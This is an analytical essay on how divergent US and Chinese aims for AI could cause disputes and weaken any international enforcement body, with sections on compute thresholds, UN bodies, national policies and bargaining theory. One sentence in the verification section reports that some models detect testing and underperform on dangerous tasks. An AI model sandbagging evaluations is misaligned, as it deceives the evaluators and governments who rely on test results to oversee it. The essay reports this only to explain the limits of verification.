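# How Different American and Chinese Aims for AI Could Cause Conflict and Weaken an International Enforcement Body

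## The two powers, the existing international bodies and what enforcement would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that learn from data to produce text, images, predictions and decisions. Newer ones can also carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose systems. The two governments compete over the technology and disagree about what it is for. International talks on AI have begun, but no international organisation can make either country follow a rule about it.

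An organisation with that power would be an *enforcement body*, meaning one that can check whether states keep AI rules, rule that a state has broken them, and impose or trigger penalties. Whether such a body could work depends heavily on what Washington and Beijing each want. A government's *national purpose* for AI is what it wants AI to achieve for the state, as shown by its declared policy and by what it funds, permits and forbids. The definition includes actions because a government can easily declare aims it does not act on. If it praises open cooperation in a speech and refuses an export licence the same week, the refusal is better evidence of its purpose.

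How do different American and Chinese aims turn into disputes? How would those disputes affect the rules an enforcement body could apply, the sites it could inspect, the penalties it could trigger and anyone's willingness to obey it?

### The technical terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers keep changing. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the leading score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the *Preliminary Report* published in July 2026 by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A system that led the field in early 2025 was well behind a year later. A rule about frontier AI therefore needs a more stable measure.

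The usual candidate is *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The total for a training run is the computer's theoretical speed in FLOP per second, multiplied by the running time in seconds and by the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. xAI's Colossus was the most powerful AI supercomputer that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identified as of March 2025. It had 200,000 chips and a theoretical speed of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If it ran for 100 days at, say, 40% of that speed, it would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

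A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule, such as a ban or a duty to report, applies. It has the merit of being a number, but it goes out of date quickly. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable models grows four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a threshold equal to the compute of today's largest training run would be one-sixteenth of the largest run's compute in two years.

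An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The UN panel sees advantages in this, especially for poorer countries, because sensitive data can stay at home and the developer cannot cut off access. But the panel also rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none", because users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and nobody can recall a published model. Inspections after publication can therefore prevent very little misuse.

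*Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For AI it could mean counting chips, examining the records of a training run or testing the finished model. Testing has limits. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the data developers choose to share. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may then perform worse on dangerous tasks than they could.

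### Why the United States and China matter most

The panel placed 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. Of the notable AI models it counted for 2025, American institutions produced 59, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. The two countries together account for about nine-tenths of each total. The United States leads China by five to one in computing power but by less than two to one in models.

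By those figures, a rule could cover at most a quarter of the computing power if Washington rejected it, and 85% if only Beijing did. The 85% overstates how effective the rule would be, because Chinese developers publish competitive open-weight models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, that people in countries that had accepted the rule could still download.

The compute shares, which news reports and policy papers have widely repeated, need some care. They come from Pilz and colleagues, who searched company announcements and other public sources for systems running by early 2025. Their dataset of about 500 systems covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and is not a ranking of the 500 largest, though they believe the split between countries is broadly representative.

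A newer estimate, made by a different method, is similar. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to calculate, in October 2026, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch researchers also worked on the earlier dataset. The earlier estimate counts known installations at a single date and the newer one counts chips delivered over several years, so China's lower share in the newer one is not evidence of a decline.

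A chip's location also doesn't determine who uses it. Chinese companies rent computers in other countries, and *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 ChinaTalk analysis, attributes roughly a fifth of China's AI compute to this remote access. That figure comes from a model and is unstable, as the same analysts had put the share at more than a third in April.

Some of the power over AI lies outside both governments. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the Dutch company ASML dominates the supply of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. A treaty binds states, so each government would have to make its own companies comply before others could hold it to its commitments.

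### Five functions of an international body

An international body can carry out *scientific assessment*, gathering evidence and reporting what researchers know and what they dispute. It can host *discussion*, in which governments state their positions and perhaps agree on a text. It can also support *technical cooperation*, which is practical joint work in areas such as standards, testing tools, training or supply chains.

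*Verification* means checking states' conduct, which requires access to sites, records or models that a state might prefer to keep closed. *Enforcement* means penalizing violations. Suppose inspectors report, as part of verification, that a country has trained a model above an agreed compute threshold without declaring it. Enforcement begins when the report leads to a formal finding of violation and that finding leads to a penalty.

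The main AI bodies are limited to technical cooperation. The table shows their position in August 2026, the date of the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

| Function | Body | Membership | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Publishes annual reports and thematic briefs |
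| Discussion | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states; companies, researchers and civil society also attend | Holds debates |
| Discussion | G7 | Seven advanced economies, including the United States but not China | Adopts leaders' declarations |
| Discussion | AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 national leaders, heads of UN agencies and company executives | Promotes wider access to digital technology |
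| Technical cooperation | Pax Silica, led by the United States | 24 signatories | Coordinates supply chains under a non-binding declaration |
| Technical cooperation | World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China | 29 countries have signed the founding agreement | Intended as a platform for cooperation on innovation |
| Verification | None | – | – |
| Enforcement | None | – | – |

The UN panel also names the joint AI committee of two standards organisations (ISO and IEC), an AI partnership at the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), and a network of national AI safety institutes. It calls such venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc". An enforcement body might well use their standards and tests, but a standards committee cannot compel a government to adopt its work.

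The European Union comes closest to being an exception. Its AI Act is binding law, and companies that place high-risk AI systems on the European market will have to report serious incidents. But the Act covers what companies do in that market, and it gives European officials no authority to check whether the American or Chinese government has kept a promise to the other. Even within its own market, the EU deferred the Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months in the summer of 2026, as Tanner and colleagues record.

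### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue together in resolution 79/325 of 2025. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) traces both back through a 2023 UN advisory body and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement.

The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States and China. They serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company, as The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reported. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science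 and regulation* (2026). No member has to endorse every point. The July report was preliminary, and the panel's next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue's second session in May 2027.

The panel's mandate is to document evidence, agreement and disagreement in a form useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because, they argued, recommendations would politicise the panel's work as a source of evidence. That restraint probably helps keep American and Chinese scientists working together on the panel. However, although the panel can warn that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, it must leave every decision about a remedy to governments.

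The resolution also limits both bodies' activities to "the non-military domain". The panel therefore left out military AI, autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. So the UN's only standing mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI cannot examine the uses that give two military rivals the most reason to distrust each other.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia. It was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states alongside companies, civil society and researchers. The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI; the gap between countries with and without AI capacity; safe and trustworthy systems; and human rights and human oversight. The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, an adviser from the White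 House science office, stressed adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty.

Before the session, six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety at the top. Governments would negotiate any future treaty, and many of them might demand access to AI in return for accepting rules about its dangers.

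The Dialogue cannot bind anyone, and the General Assembly has provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Participants at an expert meeting after the Geneva session were divided over it, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. Some saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the path forward unclear.

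### What enforcement would require

If the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above a certain compute threshold, the body enforcing the agreement would first have to know where the chips are. The best public dataset behind the panel's figures covers at most a fifth of the world's computing capacity, so the body would need declarations from states and some way to check them.

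The enforcement body would then have to decide which state was responsible for a training run. When a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips in a third country, the host state, the owner of the computers and the Chinese government could each deny responsibility. The agreement would have to specify in advance which state is responsible for such a run, and a rule based only on territory would miss a good part of Chinese activity.

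Inspectors might also need access to training records or the model itself, which companies guard as trade secrets and governments may regard as strategic assets. They would need money and skilled staff too. Chatham House, the London policy institute, points out that the British government gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than major private laboratories spend in a week. Finally, the body would have to rule against the United States or China, which together host most of the machines, and somebody would have to carry out the penalty.

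Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both powers at present, for different reasons. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them through its own law if it chooses, so it has no incentive to accept international constraints on them. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If this is right, a concession that addressed China's objection to being inspected would do little to address the American objection to being bound at all, and vice versa.

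## What Washington and Beijing want from AI

The American government's declared aim is to dominate AI, while the Chinese government's is to spread AI through its own economy and share it with poorer countries. Their aims also overlap on several points, since American policy tries to get hospitals and factories to use AI, and China has planned since 2017 to become a world leader in the technology. Conflict is more likely where both governments want something that only one of them can have.

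### American policy

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the fullest account of American aims. It describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. The White House wants to win because it expects the country with the largest network of AI companies, infrastructure and users to write the world's technical standards and to gain economically and militarily.

The plan has three parts. Under the first, federal agencies would look for regulations to repeal and steer AI funding away from states whose AI rules they consider burdensome. The second would speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power supplies. Under the third, agencies would promote exports of American AI, tighten controls on chips and resist Chinese influence in international bodies.

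This is partly a plan to build the most powerful systems first. But the White House also wrote that the main bottleneck was slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models. It singled out healthcare as a slow adopter. It proposed places where companies could test AI under relaxed rules, and studies of how much AI raises productivity in realistic work. The official online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* attributes growth and jobs ultimately to the uses of technology.

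In June 2026 President Trump added a security policy through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Under the order, officials develop a classified test of AI models' cyberattack capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

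The whole procedure is voluntary. Trump's order expressly creates no power to require a licence or permit for a new model, so a developer that skips the test breaks no rule. This is stronger evidence of the administration's aims than the order's language about security, because the administration thought the danger serious enough to warrant a classified testing programme and still let companies decide whether to release their models.

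Trump's own remarks are consistent with this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump replied a day later that he was more concerned about losing the American lead, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but did not name any.

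In November, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States led the world in "superintelligence", as The Daily Jagran reported in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good", promised to manage its bad elements and rejected "globalist regulation".

Researchers normally use *superintelligence* for a system far more capable than humans at almost every mental task, but Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the word "artificial" makes intelligence fake, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* (2026). His claim to lead in superintelligence is therefore poor evidence that his government is trying to build a superhuman system.

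### Chinese policy

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its AI Plus plan in August 2025 and addressed it to every province and ministry. The plan aims to speed up the adoption of AI in virtually every industry and part of society between 2025 and 2035. According to SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+” Action Plan*, the target is for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted new AI applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These applications include smart devices and software agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The "intelligent economy" is also meant to be a main source of growth by 2030. A phone with a built-in assistant and an agent that manages a warehouse could both count towards the adoption targets, so the percentages are better evidence of the government's priorities than of industrial change.

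*Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities* (Economic Information Daily, 2025) lists the six areas the plan covers: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's welfare, the state's capacity to govern, and international cooperation. A follow-up policy from January 2026 deals with factories. Under it, officials will select 1,000 model enterprises and build a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem (*Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University).

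China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 makes these policies part of the country's wider economic programme. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed AI Plus and called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. China's planners want AI to be widely used, and they want to stop depending on foreign suppliers for the hardware it runs on.

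President Xi Jinping gave the version of China's aims meant for foreign audiences at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026. His speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), called for open-source development, industrial use, respect for different cultures and a larger role for the UN. He asked governments to keep AI under human control and to prepare early-warning and emergency systems. He also condemned "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to American export controls.

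Xi also made offers to developing countries. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. He presented the World AI Cooperation Organization, now established in Shanghai, as an answer to poorer countries' demands.

A government's instructions to its own officials are stronger evidence of its aims than a speech to foreign guests. Xi's recommendation of open source to other countries is consistent with AI Plus, which tells Chinese officials to support it at home. His promise to put no country's security above another's is harder to match with any order the Chinese government has given its officials.

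### Five aims compared

**Technological lead** is an aim the two rivals share. China's 2017 plan set the goal of becoming a global AI leader by 2030, and AI Plus continues it, according to *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney. The American wording goes further. In the Action Plan, Trump demands "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, which only one country can have. If both governments meant exactly what they wrote, China could reach its goal without overtaking the United States, while the United States would fail as soon as China caught up. This difference in wording may not mean much, since governments choose modest words for public plans and China's investment in chips would also help it compete for first place.

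On **economic growth**, the two governments differ mainly in priority and method. Both want AI used in factories, hospitals and public offices, as well as a strong robotics industry. China's cabinet sets national adoption targets and expects provinces and ministries to help meet them. The White House relies on private companies and tries to remove obstacles to their products, although it also directs federal agencies to adopt AI. This aim leaves more room for agreement than the others, because a more productive Chinese hospital does not make an American one less productive. The two countries become rivals when their companies compete to supply the same hospitals.

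Both countries also want AI to increase their **military strength**, where one side's gain is more directly the other's loss. The White House wants AI in the armed forces to maintain American "global military preeminence". The Action Plan also includes agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to private computing in a national emergency. Xi has called for faster "intelligentization" of the Chinese military, which he wants to be largely modernised by 2035 and world-class by mid-century. Qi Haotian, a Chinese scholar, discusses these aims in a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing. He argues that each country wants to use AI to change the balance in its own favour as well as defend itself, so the usual account of an arms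 race, in which two defensive states frighten each other, is too mild.

The clearest difference in kind between American and Chinese aims is over **domestic political control**. Improving the state's capacity to govern is one of the six areas of AI Plus, and China's ruling party does not face competitive elections. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so limiting political speech is part of what the Chinese government wants from AI companies.

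The American government has political preferences about AI output too. The White House's Action Plan directs agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective" and free of imposed ideological bias. It also calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from the government's voluntary risk guidelines. These measures could influence what companies build, since the federal government is a large customer. But a company that refuses to comply loses a contract and can still offer its model to everyone else, whereas a Chinese provider cannot lawfully offer the public a service that breaks China's content rules.

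**Influence abroad** is another aim the two countries share but pursue by different means. The White House wants to export complete packages of American hardware, models, software and standards to countries that join its "AI alliance", partly, it says, to keep American allies from becoming dependent on rivals' technology. China offers open-weight models, training and a seat in a new organisation. The Daily Jagran reported that Xi also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform at a New Delhi summit of the BRICS group, which includes China, India, Brazil and Russia.

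Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a strategic motive for offering Chinese models for free. In DigiChina's July 2026 forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she argues that their popularity gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The White House similarly says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and it wants the leading ones to be American and founded on American values. Openness therefore divides the two governments less than Xi's speech suggests. Both want other countries to build on their technology, and a country that standardises on one supplier is less likely to buy from the other.

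### Are the two countries running different races?

Some analysts think American policy is based on a misunderstanding of the AI competition with China. They argue that the United States is racing to build a superintelligence while China is spreading useful applications, so the two countries are not competing for the same thing. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) makes this case, relying heavily on what one unnamed Chinese expert told a meeting in Tokyo. Kulacki works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

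The expert described hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese companies competing to sell products with immediate uses. Many work on "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Kulacki contrasts them with a few very large American companies, which receive most of the investment. He writes that the leaders of these American companies expect machine-led technological growth to become uncontrollable.

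Lu Chuanying of Tongji University offers a more careful version in the Tsinghua collection. He compares American and Chinese approaches to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system able to learn and reason across many fields instead of performing one kind of task. He calls the American approach "model-centric", meaning that the government and a handful of companies concentrate resources on better general models, then rely on technological leadership to set global standards. His main evidence is American policies on very large data centres, exports and the use of frontier models in science.

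Lu writes that Chinese strategy documents do not use the term AGI. He describes China's approach as building general-purpose infrastructure, in which the state connects computing networks, data and opportunities to try out AI in real workplaces. Because this approach relies less on a single breakthrough, China loses less if the largest models stop improving, but it may be slower to reach a breakthrough that comes suddenly. Lu also expects the approach's coordination costs to rise.

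There is good evidence that Washington and Beijing at least emphasise different things. China's cabinet chose adoption percentages as its headline targets, while the White House aims to win a race. The large American lead in computing power also suits a strategy built on the biggest models. Agents and robots dominated the programme at the Shanghai conference. Samm Sacks, a China specialist who attended, wrote in the DigiChina forum about stands full of actuators, the joints that let robots move their arms and fingers.

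The aims of Chinese companies, however, weaken the claim that the two countries have different goals. Kulacki concedes that the biggest ones also pursue AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further at the company's 2025 conference and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. During the 2026 Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to Sacks, the model was powerful enough to alarm policymakers in Washington. China's cabinet also supports such work through AI Plus, which encourages research on several approaches to AI and a larger supply of computing power.

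The claim about American aims has a similar weakness. The Action Plan has chapters on adoption, manufacturing and robotics. Kulacki accuses the administration of a "singular pursuit of AGI", but the plan's introduction, where the White House states its goals, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

Part of the contrast arises because Kulacki compares the ambitions of American company founders with the policy of the Chinese Communist Party. Leading companies in both countries want to build general AI. Both governments want to lead in AI and to see it adopted, although Beijing puts more of its effort into adoption and Washington puts more into staying ahead.

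China may also emphasise applications partly because it has limited access to advanced chips, and it might choose differently if it had more. Lu calls the two countries' paths rational choices given their different institutions, stages of development and strategic objectives, so China's choice could change as it develops. Its safety policy already shows signs of such a change. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and began giving it more attention as the models approached the frontier.

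In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) places the United States and China in the same AI contest and rejects the idea that they are running separate races. He places everyone else in a second contest, in which smaller states can get AI good enough for their purposes without building frontier models. In the contest between Washington and Beijing, he argues, the best models, the most computing power and the most talent help decide who becomes the dominant world power.

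Späth's grouping fits the military evidence well but the economic evidence less well, since a country can profit greatly from applying a model that is a few months behind the best. The most defensible conclusion is that the two governments have different expectations of how AI will produce power, and that each is also hedging in case the other is right. This affects what an enforcement body could ask of them. A limit on training compute would barely affect China if it had no interest in the most powerful models, but could preserve the American lead if China is behind and hopes to catch up.

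### Misunderstanding and real disagreement

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues were more hopeful in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), which looked at relations between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. Their main claim is that mistrust comes more from misunderstandings between cultures, and less from fundamental disagreements, than people often suppose.

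They add that real disagreement need not prevent cooperation. Countries can cooperate in one area of AI without agreeing on principles for all of them, and can sometimes agree on a practical measure while justifying it by different values. For instance, two governments might both require a human to authorise a dangerous action, even if one cares most about individual rights and the other about public order. They therefore recommend translating important documents, exchanging researchers and studying the points on which cultures seem to differ.

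Translation causes difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan*, as the CSET translators note, covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security. An American official who reads "AI security" may think of spies and stolen models when the Chinese author meant a malfunction.

"Controllable", another regular term in Chinese policy, is just as ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in the DigiChina forum that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In Shanghai, Xi also spoke of preventing "loss of control", and Arcesati knows of no earlier time he used that phrase specifically about AI. Western safety researchers use it for AI systems that act outside human direction and that people cannot easily stop. Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant systems running out of control, but she finds it unclear whether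 China's leaders share the researchers' specific worries. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before Xi spoke suggests a broader meaning, which includes preserving human judgment and power as AI spreads.

People also misread documents written in their own language. Kulacki puts "anti-American" in quotation marks, as if the Action Plan used the phrase to describe international attempts to govern AI. The plan's chapter on international bodies does not contain it. In that chapter, the White House complains that too many proposals involve burdensome regulation, promote cultural agendas out of line with American values or reflect the influence of Chinese companies. The complaint is hostile, but the White House also supports like-minded countries working together, which Kulacki's wording omits.

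Since 2020, experts have made some progress on vocabulary. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019, and each side has released three reports on terminology. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, writes in the collection that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading. Her centre hosts the talks and she wants cooperation to continue, and the participants are probably more open to agreement than the officials who control budgets and weapons. Her observation is good evidence that the two sides can understand each other's concerns, but weaker evidence that their governments will act on them.

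The misunderstanding argument is most useful where a dispute depends on what words mean, as with safety and control. It helps little with military advantage, because American and Chinese planners could understand each other's strategies perfectly and still both want the stronger army. Better understanding might even increase distrust if it confirmed that the other side was seeking an advantage. The two countries would also still differ over political control, although by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' reasoning they could leave that issue out of an agreement on, for example, dangerous biological uses.

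### Divisions within each government

So far "Washington" and "Beijing" have stood for single actors with settled wishes, but departments, companies and local governments have wishes of their own.

In the United States, responsibility for examining frontier models moved between departments in less than a year. The Action Plan chose a centre inside the Commerce Department to lead assessments of their national security risks. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber-defence agency lead on the most worrying cyber capabilities, and they must consult several other offices, including Commerce. The order also requires the Treasury Secretary to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws.

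This split between the Treasury and Commerce is one of authority, and the order alone doesn't show that they disagree about policy. But they may well see the same model differently. Commerce promotes industry, while the Treasury's responsibilities include the financial system, which a model that can break into banks would threaten.

The Commerce Department also has two conflicting jobs under the Action Plan. It promotes exports of complete American AI packages and leads the enforcement of export controls on chips. These jobs conflict in every sale to a country from which chips might reach China, so a foreign government negotiating with the United States could reasonably ask which would take priority.

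American companies do not all agree with the president either. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, while Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for such warnings. Leaders of some of the companies that an agreement would restrain were asking for more restraint than the president would support. It is unclear whether they would accept binding limits on their own products, since calling for everyone to slow down is much easier for a company than slowing down alone.

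China's political system is more centralised, but AI Plus still depends on many people outside the cabinet. Private entrepreneurs and local and regional governments are developing Chinese AI from the bottom up, according to Kulacki's Chinese source, and their companies need revenue to survive. Provincial officials with adoption targets have a reason to approve products quickly, while regulators have a reason to slow the same products down because Xi has called for more monitoring and emergency planning.

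China's central agencies are divided in a similar way. For the Shanghai conference, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, produced a plan for AI cooperation with developing countries. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, produced an initiative on governing AI agents. The two documents are compatible. But the planning agency is responsible for growth and the internet regulator for control, so they would probably want different things from an international agreement that slowed the release of new models.

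China's interests conflict most sharply over open-weight models. Xi recommends openness to the world, and free models win China friends and users abroad. But Schaefer notes that the expense of training frontier models tempts Chinese companies to keep their best ones closed and charge for access. Open models also become more dangerous to release as they grow more powerful. Arcesati adds that media reports suggest China may restrict foreign access to open models, and that the motive could be safety or fear of losing know-how. An international rule against publishing the most powerful models would therefore damage one of Beijing's main tools of influence, but it would suit Chinese companies that would rather sell access, and perhaps some of their regulators.

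## How different aims turn into disputes

Governments that want different things from AI can sometimes trade concessions, and they would have less to trade if they wanted exactly the same thing. Suppose Washington cared most about keeping its lead in frontier training, while Beijing cared most about supplying AI to developing countries. Each could give way on the issue that mattered less to it, and both would be better off.

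Disputes arise in four main ways. A common rule may burden one government more than the other. Both may want an advantage that only one can have. One may misread the other's intentions, or fear that the other will break a deal later.

### Why a deal usually exists

The political scientist James Fearon set out the basic theory in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why states fight when fighting is so expensive. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20). Both do better from any peaceful split that gives each more than $30, which leaves a wide range of possible deals.

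More generally, let *p* be the chance that state A wins, and let *c*A and *c*B be the costs of war to states A and B, measured as shares of what is at stake. If both states are indifferent to risk, any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B is better for both than war. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the two costs, so higher costs leave more room for a deal.

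Most disputes over AI fall far short of war, but they are costly too. Export bans reduce companies' sales, and retaliation can halt factory production. The same reasoning suggests that the United States and China could usually find an agreement that both would prefer to a long dispute.

Fearon's theory assumes that states can divide whatever they are arguing about. He thinks they usually can, because they can pay each other or link the dispute to other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. American and Chinese negotiators could similarly link a limit on AI models to chip sales or tariffs. If there is nearly always a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting, the theory still has to explain why governments fail to reach it.

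### A rule that costs one side more

Governments can agree that they need a rule and still disagree about which one. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, found this pattern in broadcasting, telecommunications, radio frequency allocation and observing the earth from space. The states' main difficulty was choosing among arrangements on the Pareto frontier, where no state can gain unless another loses. He attributes the outcomes to the states' interests and relative power.

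The payoffs below show how this could happen with AI. They are an illustration, not estimates of real costs and benefits.

| Outcome | Payoff to the United States | Payoff to China |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Limit on frontier training | 2 | 4 |
| Limit on open release and deployment | 4 | 2 |

The United States wants the limit on release, while China wants it on training. Both governments prefer either rule to no agreement, but the talks could still stall, even if both were honest and neither wished the other harm.

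The payoffs rest on two assumptions that are open to question. The first is that China would lose less than the United States from a ceiling on training, because it has much less computing power. The second is that China would lose more from a limit on release, because open-weight models are one of its main means of influence abroad.

The effect of a training limit depends on where negotiators set it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict limit, with an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban new training above a fairly low compute threshold. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They accept that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead",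 which fits the payoffs in the table. That lead may be small, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

A different limit could make the American lead permanent. If negotiators set it just above the compute used for China's best models and let American companies keep using the stronger models they had already trained, China could never lawfully train a model on the same scale. Better training methods might still narrow the gap, unless the agreement also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose. China's payoff from such a rule could easily fall below 1, in which case it would prefer no agreement. Two governments might therefore both support "a limit on training" but want opposite rules.

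The American payoff of 4 from a limit on release is also doubtful, because the limit would restrict the American open models that the White House wants to promote.

### An advantage only one can have

Even if the United States and China both have good AI, only one of them can have the best. A government competing for first place cares about *relative gains*, meaning its gains compared with its rival's, as distinct from its absolute gains.

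To add this concern to the example, suppose each government subtracts *k* times the other's payoff from its own. The training limit is then worth 2 − 4*k* to the United States, and no agreement is worth 1 − *k*. The United States rejects the limit when *k* exceeds 1/3, because 2 − 4*k* is then less than 1 − *k*, even though the limit would double its own payoff before the subtraction. China's payoffs mirror the American ones, so it rejects the release limit at the same point.

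A more equal deal would remain acceptable to both sides at higher values of *k*. If a package of weaker versions of both rules gave each side 3, it would be worth 3 − 3*k* to each, and both would accept it until *k* reached 1. At that point each government cares only about the gap between their gains, so they can no longer both benefit.

Political scientists have argued about how often concern about relative gains prevents cooperation. Joseph Grieco made the best-known case that it does, using trade negotiations between the United States and Europe. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts that the negotiators in such cases bargained hard for advantage. But he finds little evidence that either side feared the other would use its gains for military threats or economic extortion. Without that fear, a government that wants a larger share of the benefits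 has an ordinary bargaining problem.

Duncan Snidal pointed out that Grieco had not explained why states couldn't divide the gains so that neither became stronger relative to the other. Grieco replied that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible to expect them to bargain the problem away routinely. Snidal's objection matters in the example because, when *k* is between 1/3 and 1, each government rejects the rule that favours its rival but would still accept the equal package. Relative gains would then prevent agreement only if the negotiators could not design such a package.

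Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, whereas scholars had mostly treated it as a preference that states either had or lacked. A government that is indifferent to its rival's welfare may still worry about the rival's gains if the rival could later use them against it.

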